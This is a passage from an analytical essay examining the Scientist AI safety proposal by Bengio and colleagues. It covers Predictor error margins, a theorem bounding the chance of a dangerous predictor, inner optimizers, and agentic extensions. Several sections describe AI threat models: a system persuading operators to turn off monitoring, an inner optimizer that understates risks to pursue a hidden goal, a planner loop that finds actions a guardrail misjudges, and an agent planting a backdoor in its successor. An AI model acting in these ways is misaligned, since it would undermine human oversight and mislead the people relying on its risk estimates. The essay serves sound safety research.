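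The assumption of convergence has some support. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only at the posterior, so a Predictor that minimised it perfectly would match the posterior. But a network may be too small to do so, or training may stall first. Training also uses only a sample of questions, and a network that does well on those may do badly on unusual questions that people ask later. Language models generally improve with more computation, so convergence seems plausible for everyday questions. It is less obvious for rare questions about catastrophes, which matter most for the Guardrail.

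The assumption also puts no limit on how much compute training may need before the error shrinks. It would still be true if the error began to fall from 30 points only after training had used more electricity than the world produces.

In Appendix A of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues derive a safety result from the same convergence. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, then the Predictor behind its Guardrail approaches the posterior behind that Guardrail. So if the guarded posterior would add an acceptable amount of risk over a whole deployment, the trained system will too, in the limit. They offer this as a fallback for readers who reject an assumption behind their separate bound on the chance of training a dangerous Predictor. The fallback is weak because it doesn't cover Predictors trained for a finite time, which include every Predictor that will ever be deployed.

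### Turning a risk into a true-or-false question

The argument about confident answers applies to statements that the data can settle. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Bengio (2025) described the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that, in the limit, it may answer "unknown" even when it has the information to classify a statement as true or false, but people can trust its confident answers.

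Most questions about harm cannot be settled in advance. For example, nobody can deduce from photographs whether a guest will fall ill. Bengio's solution is to ask about the probability instead. "The posterior probability of illness is below 1 per cent" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, just as "8,633 is a prime number" is either true or false. A person without a pencil might give the second statement a 50 per cent chance, but only calculation can settle it, by showing that it is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

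A system could therefore release an action only when the Predictor assigns a high probability to the posterior risk being below the limit. Bengio advises against acting when the Predictor is uncertain. This lets the Predictor's output reflect uncertainty caused by too little computation. However, the same network also estimates this probability, so a high value is trustworthy only if the network has converged on questions of that kind. The convergence assumption is therefore still needed.

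### A margin of 0.4 points

The simpler method in Claim 4.18 of the 2026 paper is to leave a margin for the Predictor's error. For example, a developer may want to block every action with a posterior harm probability of 1 per cent or more. If the Predictor's estimates are never wrong by more than 0.4 percentage points, the system releases only actions with estimates below 0.6 per cent. An action estimated at 0.59 per cent then has a posterior harm probability of at most 0.99 per cent.

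A trained network cannot be expected to stay within the error bound on every question, so the claim allows the bound to fail on a small share of them. If that share is 0.1 per cent, the margin offers no protection on about 1,000 in a million questions.

That need not mean 1,000 dangerous releases, since many of those questions may concern harmless actions. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are over the limit. If the failures fall at random, they affect about 10 of these dangerous actions. If they all fall on dangerous actions, perhaps because those are the least familiar, they affect 1,000, or a tenth of the total. The guarantee is the same in both cases because it concerns the average over expected questions.

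Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the convergence guarantee, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions after any finite amount of training. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when someone runs a new kind of experiment.

Rare errors become a bigger problem when an AI agent proposes thousands of plans and carries out whichever one passes, because it may keep finding plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates. The Guardrail then receives different questions from those on which the developer measured a 0.1 per cent failure rate. The 2024 paper listed this as an open problem. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit such weaknesses. He said he had plans for this but did not describe them.

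The 0.4 in the example is invented. To find the corresponding number for a real network, the developer would have to compare the Predictor with the posterior, but developers train a Predictor because nobody can compute the posterior.

Developers could try several substitutes:

- They could use small problems with an exact answer, such as the slot machines. This would catch a bad training method, but the error on 1,024 theories may be a poor guide to the error on open-ended questions.
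- They could compare predictions with what happens. About 300 similar releases without an incident would give 95 per cent confidence that the risk of each was below 1 per cent. For a risk of one in a million, they would need about three million. And this tests the Predictor against the world, so a mismatch could come from the posterior.
- They could look at the training loss, if they could convert it into an average error. But an average error of 0.001 points could mean an error of a whole point on one question in a thousand.
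- They could train a second network to estimate the error of the first. Bengio and colleagues suggest an explicit estimator of the error in the Guardrail's risk estimates as future work. It could help if the two networks made different mistakes, but its own accuracy would need checking too.

Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited computation to future work. Until someone does so, the rule calls for a margin of unknown size.

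The number would also have to be very small for the harms that worry Bengio most. A developer who wants to block any action with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cannot use a Predictor that may be off by 0.4 percentage points, which is 4,000 times that limit. The 2026 Guardrail has the same problem in another form, because it compares the log-odds of harm with and without an answer. Suppose releasing an answer raises the posterior risk from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent, a very large increase of 3.0 in log-odds. A Predictor that gave 0.02 per cent in both cases would be off by only 0.38 percentage points, yet the Guardrail would calculate an added risk of zero.

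### Hazards that the posterior misses

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could still let the restaurant serve poisonous mushrooms. A posterior of 0.85 per cent would correctly summarise the photographs, and the average risk would be under the limit.

The cautious hypothesis from the 2024 paper would have stopped the meal. The 2026 Guardrail instead uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over theories. Bengio and colleagues expect uncertainty about a hazard to make the Guardrail more careful, and it does, with the lookalike theory contributing 0.60 of the 0.85 points. But the average weights each theory by its probability, so it offers less protection than the 2024 rule when the unlikely theory is true. In return, the system avoids much of the paralysis seen in the slot-machine experiment. That seems a reasonable trade for ordinary harms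 but is harder to defend for irreversible ones.

The 2026 accuracy argument also requires a correct model of the world to be among the candidates, as in the coin example. Bengio and colleagues reply that their candidates include anything expressible in language, mathematics or code, which should cover every known scientific theory. A correct model is therefore likely to be included, but it may start with a tiny probability because the suggested prior strongly favours short descriptions, and there may be too little data to raise that probability.

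Some errors would remain no matter how much ordinary data was collected. The 2024 paper compares the theory that a variable tracks harm with the theory that it tracks recorded harm. The two make identical predictions while the records are accurate. If the restaurant learns of illness only through complaints, a system that discouraged complaints would appear to have made the food safer. With a low enough cut-off, the 2024 rule would very probably retain both theories, so a system that counted tampering with the records as harm could avoid ever doing it.

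The Predictor might also come to use "harm" in a different sense. Asked at the 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved variables would drift. He suggested tests that compare them with the meanings an ordinary language model would give. Such tests would catch a Predictor with an odd notion of illness but miss a mistake that both systems shared.

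### When the system abstains

In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection about limited data and computation. They say that guarantees in the limit are normal in learning theory and that the Explainer's averaging reduces the error at run time. They recommend conservative margins for the remaining error and, where safety is critical, abstaining whenever uncertainty is large.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but abstention can make the system much less useful. In the example with the 0.4-point margin, the system blocks actions that the developer's own rule would allow. It may even block an action with a posterior risk of 0.2 per cent, because the Predictor could estimate that risk at 0.6 per cent. If the error bound were a full percentage point, the limit for release would fall to zero and the system would release nothing. A developer who cannot measure the error therefore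 has a strong commercial reason to assume it is small.

More data may not cure the excess caution. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories might fit a dataset of any size and still count harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that the system could instead learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. This could work for routine tasks, but it is less promising for research, where scientists would most want help with unanswered questions, which are often the most uncertain.

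Abstaining can itself be dangerous, as when an insulin pump's software must decide whether to give a dose. Suppose the Predictor puts the risk of serious harm at 5 per cent with the dose and 8 per cent without it. The 2026 Guardrail handles this case because it compares the two risks and finds that the dose adds none. But if each estimate could be wrong by 4 percentage points, the risk is between 1 and 9 per cent with the dose and between 4 and 12 per cent without it. A margin can't resolve this, because it works by favouring the safer choice, and either choice could be the more dangerous one.

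Bengio and colleagues say that designers of agents need a conservative default action to fall back on. The pump might repeat the last dose a doctor approved and sound an alarm. Someone would have to show that this default was safe without relying on the Predictor's estimates, because the default exists for cases where those estimates are in doubt.

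## The 2026 bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor

Convergence to the posterior protects people only if the Predictor is trained without limit, and developers have to stop training at some point. A partly trained Predictor's answers differ from the posterior on many questions, and some patterns of difference could be dangerous. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor that would cause a specified harm even with its Guardrail in place.

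Theorem 5.26 limits the probability of a dangerous predictor at every step of training. When the paper came out, LawZero described the chance as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem's limit is the product of two quantities that nobody has measured, so the case that the chance is small rests on informal arguments about those quantities.

### What makes a Predictor dangerous

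In one of the paper's examples, the harmful event H is that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by persuading operators to turn off monitoring. Designers choose H and set A_safe, the most risk that a whole deployment may add. The risk that a Predictor Q adds is

a_H(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | Q's answers go out through the Guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | the system withholds every answer),

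where Pₙ is the posterior and a negative result counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe. Suppose the probability of H is one in 10,000 if the system stays silent and one in 1,000 if it answers. The added risk is then 2.3. An A_safe of 1, which lets a deployment multiply the odds of H by about 2.7, would make this Predictor dangerous.

The definition doesn't depend on a Predictor's motives, so one that steers people on purpose and one that makes unlucky mistakes are equally dangerous if they add the same risk. The definition also measures risk by the posterior, so a hazard that the posterior misses doesn't count.

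Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a fixed floor with the floor itself before taking the logit, to avoid infinite values. With a floor of one in a million, a deployment that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in ten million would count as adding no risk. Designers who care about such catastrophes would need a much lower floor.

### Comparing Predictors with the same loss

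Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so the same procedure gives a different Predictor each time. The theorem bounds the fraction of these runs that would end in a dangerous Predictor.

Almost all random Predictors are far from the posterior and therefore have a high training loss. Training lowers this loss, so Bengio and colleagues divide Predictors into narrow loss bands of equal width and compare trained Predictors only with random ones in the same band.

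R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that, at any step,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The following figures are invented, with C_bad set at 100.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Most that could be dangerous after training | Share of training runs that end in the band |
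|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 100 in a million | 0% |
| Middle | 3 in a million | 300 in a million | 10% |
| Low | 2 in a million | 200 in a million | 90% |

Across all the runs, at most 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 200 = 210 Predictors in a million are dangerous. The last step of the proof is that an average over the bands can't exceed the figure for the worst band, which gives the theorem's slightly looser limit of 100 × 3 = 300 in a million.

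The proof is correct, but the bound is useful only if C_bad is small as well as finite. With finitely many bands, a finite C_bad always exists under the paper's assumptions, because training cannot raise a fraction above 1. If C_bad were a million in the example, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 3, which is true of any probability.

The theorem also bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor at each training step separately. A developer who saves 100 versions during a run and chooses one might choose a dangerous one. Without a further argument about how the developer chooses, the bound for the chosen version is up to 100 times as high.

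### Ten thousand mistakes by a chatbot's Guardrail

Bengio and colleagues use a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R_shell might be tiny. A Predictor serves as the chatbot's Guardrail and judges each reply before the user sees it. H is severe mental-health harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. A single bad reply would probably not cause H. The chatbot would have to make users more vulnerable over a long period, and the Guardrail would have to keep approving replies it should have blocked.

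Suppose the harm requires 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. Suppose also that, within each loss band, 1 in 100 Predictors makes any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is (1/100)^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

Now suppose the errors have a common cause. One Predictor in 100 has learned to treat "thank you" as a sign that a user is well, but these users stay polite as they get worse. A Predictor with this flaw makes all 10,000 errors, and one without it makes none. The chance of each error is still 1 in 100, but the chance of all 10,000 occurring together is now also 1 in 100.

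In one intermediate case, each user's 100 errors have a common cause but different users' errors are independent, and the fraction is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The rate of single errors is the same in all three cases, so we can infer very little about R_shell from it.

Bengio and colleagues say that their 1 in 100 is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors with the whole pattern, whatever the cause. The polite users therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they remove the main reason the 1 in 100 example gives for expecting R_shell to be tiny. Defending a figure like 10^-20,000 would require ruling out every shared flaw that occurs more often than that.

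Common flaws seem likely in a neural network, because the same weights produce all of its answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a general way to construct them. The method starts with any condition that holds throughout training but not after release, and defines "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so no one can tell from the data which of the two the system has learned. For the chatbot, the condition might be that conversations last less than an hour. Bengio and colleagues would expect the posterior to give some weight to the saferous interpretation, which should make the Guardrail more careful. But a Predictor that overlooked it could, because of that one mistake, go wrong in every long conversation.

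Bengio gave an earlier version of the rarity argument in his 2025 talk, using the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^-200. Go programs nevertheless beat the best professionals, because training rewards winning and so leads them to learn general skills that apply to every move. A trait that is extremely rare among random networks can therefore be common among trained ones. Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent dangerous Predictors from becoming common in this way, by never rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. That removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be large, although training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

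The rarity argument is also weaker for harms that require fewer errors. If releasing one answer would give a poisoner a missing step, and 1 in 100 Predictors would wrongly release it, then 1 in 100 Predictors is dangerous in this way, even if errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large errors.

### A geometric argument for rarity

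Bengio and colleagues give a more careful argument in Appendix B. A Predictor's disagreement with the posterior is like an arrow in a space with a separate direction for roughly every possible question. Predictors in the same loss band have arrows of similar length that point in different directions. A Predictor is dangerous only if its arrow extends far enough along the directions that matter for H.

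In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point anywhere. Let d be the number of directions, m the number that matter for H, and p = m/d. The harmful directions account, on average, for a share p of the arrow's squared length. For any v larger than p, the probability that they account for a share of at least v is no more than

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − p))]).

If 10,000 of a million directions matter, p is 1 per cent. If a Predictor is dangerous once the harmful share reaches 2 per cent, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most about 10 to the power of minus 850. If danger requires a share of 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 10 to the power of minus 31,000.

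Training may then increase the fraction by some factor. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of that factor to grow with m at most, not with the much larger d. If the logarithm were exactly m, training could multiply the fraction by e^10,000, or about 10^4,300. This would leave no useful limit in the 2 per cent case, but in the 10 per cent case the limit would still be about 10^-27,000.

The geometric argument is therefore much stronger when a Predictor has to make unusually large errors to be dangerous. In the second case, its average squared error on the harmful questions must be ten times its overall average. Early in training, when ordinary errors are large, a Predictor may be dangerous without reaching that ratio.

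The assumption that all directions are equally likely is also doubtful, since a common flaw makes some much likelier than others. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change greatly with little effect on its loss. They require training to give safety-related questions a minimum share of the weight, so that errors on them affect the loss. This may not help much with a narrow flaw. If a billion such questions equally share 10 per cent of the weight, the 10,000 that the chatbot gets wrong carry only a millionth of the total weight.

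### A posterior that is safe behind its Guardrail

The safety argument also assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail (a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe). If it would not be, training could make matters worse, because the best-trained Predictors would resemble a dangerous posterior and R_shell could be close to 1. LawZero's claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" depends on the same assumption.

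Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the Guardrail releases 10,000 answers that each add just under 0.001 to the log-odds of H, and that these amounts add up. The total is almost 10, enough to raise a probability of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance between the answers, so if A_safe were 1, each answer could add at most 0.0001. But somebody would first have to show how the risks combine, because two halves of a recipe may be dangerous only when put together.

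An honest answer can also be dangerous. In *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal, a critic imagines asking the system how to cure cancer. Its answer might include building an AI agent to do the work. That answer might well be correct, so making the system more accurate would not prevent it. The Guardrail would have to detect the danger.

Some evidence from other systems suggests that developers shouldn't assume a guardrail will work. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested several ways of using predictions to guide agents built on language models. When predictions constrained the agent's decisions, one model, Terra, scored 5.78 points higher on safety but 4.66 points lower on completing tasks. When predictions only informed the agent's decisions, they often changed what it did without making it safer. The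 predictors tested were not Scientist AI Predictors. The constrained setting is the closer comparison because Scientist AI's Guardrail blocks answers rather than offering advice.

### A planner inside the Predictor

An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained network that pursues a goal the training code doesn't specify. A Predictor with an inner optimizer could be dangerous even if its loss were low, because it might answer ordinary questions accurately but understate a risk whenever doing so served that goal.

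Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors does not matter, because an inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to bring about H. They argue that this pattern is rare in every loss band and that no training signal favors it. If training reached the exact posterior, an inner optimizer would have no errors to exploit.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because an inner optimizer would also be a common cause of the errors. In his talk, Bengio proposed measuring agency by the number of bits needed to specify the actions that achieve a goal. By that measure, specifying the chatbot's 10,000 errors one by one takes about 66,000 bits, and doubling the number of users doubles the bits. But the rule "understate the risk for anyone who trusts the chatbot" is equally short for 100 users and for a million. If random networks follow simple rules more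 often than they produce long lists of arbitrary answers, Predictors with such a rule may be much more common than we would calculate by treating the errors as independent.

Training could also favour inner optimizers by accident. A Predictor that forecasts what a chess player or a company will do needs some way to work out plans, and an inner optimizer could use the same method. Bengio and colleagues accept that capability, coherence and fit to the data could each be correlated with danger. They suggest testing whether measurements available during training, such as the size of the updates, reveal which Predictors in a loss band are dangerous. If they do, training could be selecting dangerous Predictors through the measured properties, and C_bad might be large.

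The posterior may also include theories in which a hidden malicious agent influenced the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that giving weight to such a theory differs from acting like the agent. If the theory were likely, the posterior would assign a high probability to the harms the agent wanted, and the Guardrail would withhold more answers. They count a Predictor that hid this risk as one that deviates from the posterior, so the question of how rare such Predictors are applies here too.

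### Information that the Predictor does not report

A related objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio credits to Paul Christiano and collaborators. A network may contain information that its answers leave out. For example, its internal activity might track that a user is getting worse while its risk estimate stays low. Training it to answer accurately on known cases does not guarantee that its answers will reflect this information in new ones.

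Scientist AI partly solves this problem by putting the reasoning into words. Suppose the Explainer proposes that the user has stopped sleeping and that the chatbot is encouraging him to avoid his friends. If the Predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that both statements are true, and a 50 per cent chance of serious harm if they are, the total risk must be at least 35 per cent. Training penalises answers that are inconsistent with these estimates, such as a final answer of 1 per cent. An auditor could also read the statements and see where the number came from.

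This makes it harder for a Predictor to give a reassuring number alongside alarming reasons. It helps less if the Explainer never proposes the alarming statements, or if the Predictor also understates their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain information it cannot express in statements, and that an inner optimizer might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the optimizer would either leave signs in those explanations or have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors. The safety case therefore doesn't need a full solution to the latent-knowledge problem, but only if R_shell and C_bad are small enough.

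### Searching for dangerous Predictors

The 2026 paper proposes a way to test the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many random Predictors, do many independent training runs and record the losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where trained Predictors tend to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but Bengio and colleagues say that such probes cannot certify it on their own.

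A clean result would prove little. As with incident-free releases, researchers would need about three million safe examples to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, and no experiment could confirm a rate as low as 10 to the power of minus 20,000.

An adversarial search targets dangerous Predictors, so it may find them even if they are extremely rare. To estimate how common such Predictors are, researchers would have to know how strongly the search favours them. They would also need a substitute for a_H(Q), because calculating a_H(Q) requires the posterior.

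The low-loss bands are particularly hard to sample because R_shell concerns random Predictors that have a low loss before any training, and random sampling is unlikely to produce one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of training with added noise that can explore many networks with similar losses. These methods may help, but researchers would have to show that the sampled networks are representative of the band.

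Small experiments could still test the most doubtful step, the move from rare single errors to an extremely rare pattern of errors. Suppose researchers trained 10,000 small Predictors on a problem with a known posterior, then found that 100 failed one safety question and 100 failed another. If the errors were independent, about one Predictor would fail both. If 50 did, the errors would clearly have a common cause. The experiment would show whether multiplying the error rates is even roughly right, though it would not reveal R_shell for a large Predictor.

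### Responses to the argument

Nobody outside the project appears to have published a detailed assessment of Theorem 5.26 since July 2026. The forum critic's post was online by May, so it does not address the theorem, but two of its objections are relevant to the theorem's assumptions.

The first is that a system trained on human writing may learn to play a malicious character, so training could make dangerous Predictors more common. LawZero takes this concern seriously, citing Anthropic's finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to reproduce it. LawZero's answer is contextualization, which researchers could test by training similar models on contextualized and ordinary text and comparing how often each reproduces the behaviour.

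The critic's second objection is that a system cannot learn what causes what from data alone, without making causal assumptions or taking actions. The objection applies to a_H(Q) because it is a causal quantity, the difference that releasing the answers makes to the probability of H. Someone replied to the post that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. Scientist AI can also learn from experiments that people have already run. But there may be no experiment on how millions of people respond to a new AI system, and then the posterior's estimate would depend heavily on its prior.

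*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable to the design, but recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with different and partly independent controls, which is a sensible response to common flaws. If the Predictor and a second control each miss 1 in 100 dangerous replies, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same reply only 1 time in 10,000. But they could still miss the same 1 in 100 if both learned from the same transcripts that polite users are well.

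## Non-agentic AI as a final state or as a step to safe agents

Bengio's proofs concern a Predictor that answers questions, but the leading AI companies are building agents. Supporters of the Predictor may want it for different reasons. Some hope that systems that only answer questions could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, so that nobody would need general agents. Others expect companies to build agents anyway and want the Predictor to check their actions. Researchers could also use it to work out how to build safe agents, which would make it an intermediate step, as Conjecture says of its own systems.

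A laboratory could pursue all three aims at once, but they have different standards for success, and the Predictor could meet one standard while failing another.

### What the 2025 paper claims

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues make a case for all three, with varying confidence. They argue that people can have "many" of the benefits of AI without general agents. Their main example is science, where AI has already predicted how proteins fold without being a general agent.

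Choosing experiments looks more like acting. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing them by information gain, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a baker's bread won't rise, and dead yeast and a cold kitchen are equally likely causes, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. The baker could put some yeast in warm sugar water, where it foams 95 per cent of the time if it is alive and 5 per cent of the time if it is dead. Either result would make one cause 95 per cent likely and leave about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits. Baking another loaf the same way would gain nothing, because it would fail to rise in both cases. A trained generator would propose informative experiments, the Guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical ones, and people would carry out the rest.

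Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about guarding other companies' agents. They say more research is needed on whether a guardrail would be enough, especially if an agent hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent itself, and they suggest starting with "a Scientist AI turned into an agent". Bengio emphasised this idea in 2026, but it had already appeared in part of one sentence in 2025.

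The third use is to study agents themselves. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the Predictor to investigate whether anyone can make a superintelligent agent safe, and if so how. They prefer to use a Predictor rather than an agent for this work because an untrusted agent might insert a back door into its successor's code. They want a safe superintelligent agent because people might need one to defend themselves against a rogue system.

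The paper ends with a call for researchers to develop general systems that are not full agents. In 2025, Bengio was therefore recommending non-agentic AI as the direction to take and treating safe agents as a subject to investigate.

### Oracles, tools and services

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is much older than LawZero. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, called such a system an oracle AI and examined ways of controlling one, including physical isolation and attempts to shape its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue those goals by choosing what to say.

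Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers thought the only way to train an oracle was to reward it for good predictions. He called this a huge flaw, because a lie today could improve the oracle's later predictions by bringing it more computing power or by making the world simpler and therefore easier to predict.

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. For example, a machine could erase one answer in a hundred before anyone sees it, and only the erased answers would earn a score once the outcome is known. The oracle then gains nothing by influencing its readers, because answers that people read are never scored. However, it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so it can't help someone who wants to know what a public warning would do.

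In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe past work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They want instead to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known case against stopping at systems that only advise, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a tool has to wait for a person, so businesses that use tools will lose to businesses whose systems act by themselves. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

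In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI progress does not have to lead to general agents. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers automate AI research and produce a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task. Some services might act as agents within a narrow job. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

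Branwen's economic argument is stronger for work that needs many quick approvals than for slow projects that need few. If a company answers 2,000 customers a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to approve each reply, approval takes almost 17 hours, or about a full day's work for two people. A competitor whose agent replies without approval saves both salaries. But a three-year drug trial loses very little if a scientist spends a week deciding whether to start it. A Predictor could therefore provide much of the benefit in medicine and research while businesses still paid for agents elsewhere.

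The argument about intelligence is harder to settle. Bengio replied to 80,000 Hours that a good Predictor can also calculate which experiment would be most informative, but added that a system built to recommend experiments in this way already enters "the realm of agentic systems". A year earlier, he and his colleagues had used the same method to show why science might not need agents.

Wiblin also raised the problem of practical skill. Not long ago, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and they needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. Bengio answered that the Predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. Nobody has yet shown that a Predictor trained this way can compete with an agent that learns by practising.

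### A shop that wants better reviews

Users don't have to wait for LawZero to build an agent, because they can put a Predictor in a loop with a planner. Suppose an online shop sells rucksacks and has an average rating of 4.1 stars. The owner wants 4.5 by the end of the month and sets up the following loop. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

1. A language model, the planner, suggests a hundred actions.
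2. A short program asks the Predictor how likely the shop is to reach 4.5 stars after each action.
3. The Guardrail removes any action that adds too much risk of a harm H, which here is that the shop misleads its customers.
4. The program carries out the highest-scoring action that remains, writes the result in a log and starts again, with the log as context.

The Predictor estimates the chance of success at 15 per cent for replying faster to complaints, 30 per cent for improving the zips, and 70 per cent for paying customers to delete bad reviews. All these estimates may be unbiased, but the loop still steers the rating towards 4.5 stars rather than 4.1, because the program always picks the action most likely to raise it. The log also provides the memory that the Predictor lacks, and the program can act, so the loop as a whole is an agent.

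In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that some of the risks of agents return when people ask the system for plans. Choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may produce a plan that exploits a loophole in them.

Paying for deletions fails the check. If the risk of misleading customers is 2 per cent without the payments and 40 per cent with them, the added risk in log-odds is about 3.5, well above a threshold of 0.5. In the next round, the planner suggests several variations, including sending unhappy customers a voucher with a link for editing their review. Suppose the posterior risk is 20 per cent, an added risk of 2.5, but the Predictor estimates only 3 per cent, an added risk of 0.4. The voucher then passes the check, and because it is also very likely to raise the rating, the program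 sends it out.

Even rare errors add up over many rounds. If the Guardrail passes 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it has passed at least one is 63 per cent after 1,000 different harmful suggestions and over 99 per cent after 5,000. Even a planner without malice can make such suggestions, because misleading customers is a good way to raise a rating.

Theorem 5.26 still holds here, but Bengio and colleagues' main reason for expecting its bound to be tiny no longer applies. Training may not favor errors that fit together, but in the shop example the planner finds the errors after training, and the program acts on them. This may happen even with an ordinary Predictor that makes only a few scattered mistakes.

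The exact posterior would have blocked the voucher, but its safety in general depends on how people use its answers. Someone who had shown that it was safe for a question-answering website would still have to show that it was safe in the loop.

Consequence-invariant training doesn't close the gap, because it covers the Predictor and not the planner. If the owner tries three planners and keeps the one that raises the rating most, the owner has selected a planner for its effects on the world without breaking any rule about training the Predictor. This could favor a planner that is good at suggesting actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for choices made outside the Predictor, which might reveal this practice. They present that rule as sufficient for their analysis of the Predictor and leave richer forms of agency to future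 work.

### The agent that Bengio now wants to build

By April 2026, Bengio thought he had explained his plan badly. He told 80,000 Hours that his presentations had focused a lot on non-agentic predictors as safe oracles, while people were demanding and building agents. The first product in LawZero's programme is now a guardrail, and the next step is an "agentic Scientist AI". Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could give the agent the same kind of guarantees.

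This goes further than using the Predictor as a research tool, because the Predictor becomes part of the agent. The system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses what to do based on those estimates. This is close to the shop's loop. The main difference is that one network answers the questions about both actions and harm, so its developer controls both sets of answers. Bengio would train the part that chooses actions not to optimise where the Guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject an action if the answer about it was unreliable.

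In the shop, this might work well. If the Predictor put the voucher's risk at 1 to 25 per cent, the system would reject the voucher. But if the Predictor was overconfident and wrongly put the risk at 2 to 4 per cent, the voucher could still pass.

The proof applies the rarity argument that Bengio uses for the Predictor to an agent that achieves a "challenging and harmful" goal. Bengio said that the proof doesn't depend on these uncertainty estimates.

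That is harder to accept for an agent than for a Predictor. Developers train an agent to do difficult tasks, and some of the skills it needs, such as persuading people, can also cause harm. The best defence is probably that this agent would learn from past records, with no reward for its own results. It could learn that a message persuades customers without ever being rewarded for persuading them. This would remove one source of dangerous goals. But the agent would still search for actions that score well, and it could still find ones that the Guardrail misjudges.

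The July 2026 paper doesn't resolve whether non-agentic AI is a final state or a step to safe agents. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees do not preclude using the Predictor in an agentic system, but they leave the safety of such systems out of scope. Their guarantee also covers only a single Predictor, and they leave open whether it would hold when several interact. A company running many agents built on the Predictor would need results on both points.

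The paper and the interview also seem to differ on where the system's agency comes from. In the paper, any agency the system needs comes from ordinary code that auditors can read. In the interview, Bengio described a network that developers train to choose actions. The two accounts are compatible if the network only supplies probabilities and the code chooses the actions. But an agent with millions of possible actions can't score them all, so some trained component would have to select which ones to consider, and auditors couldn't tell from the code why it selected those.

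Bengio's argument for controlling both the agent and its guardrail also weakens the case for guarding other people's agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", because there will always be some way past an imperfect guardrail. If another company trains the agent, LawZero controls only the guardrail. He still wants to release the guardrail first, because it would reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers more time to build a safe agent.

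### Too late, or too expensive

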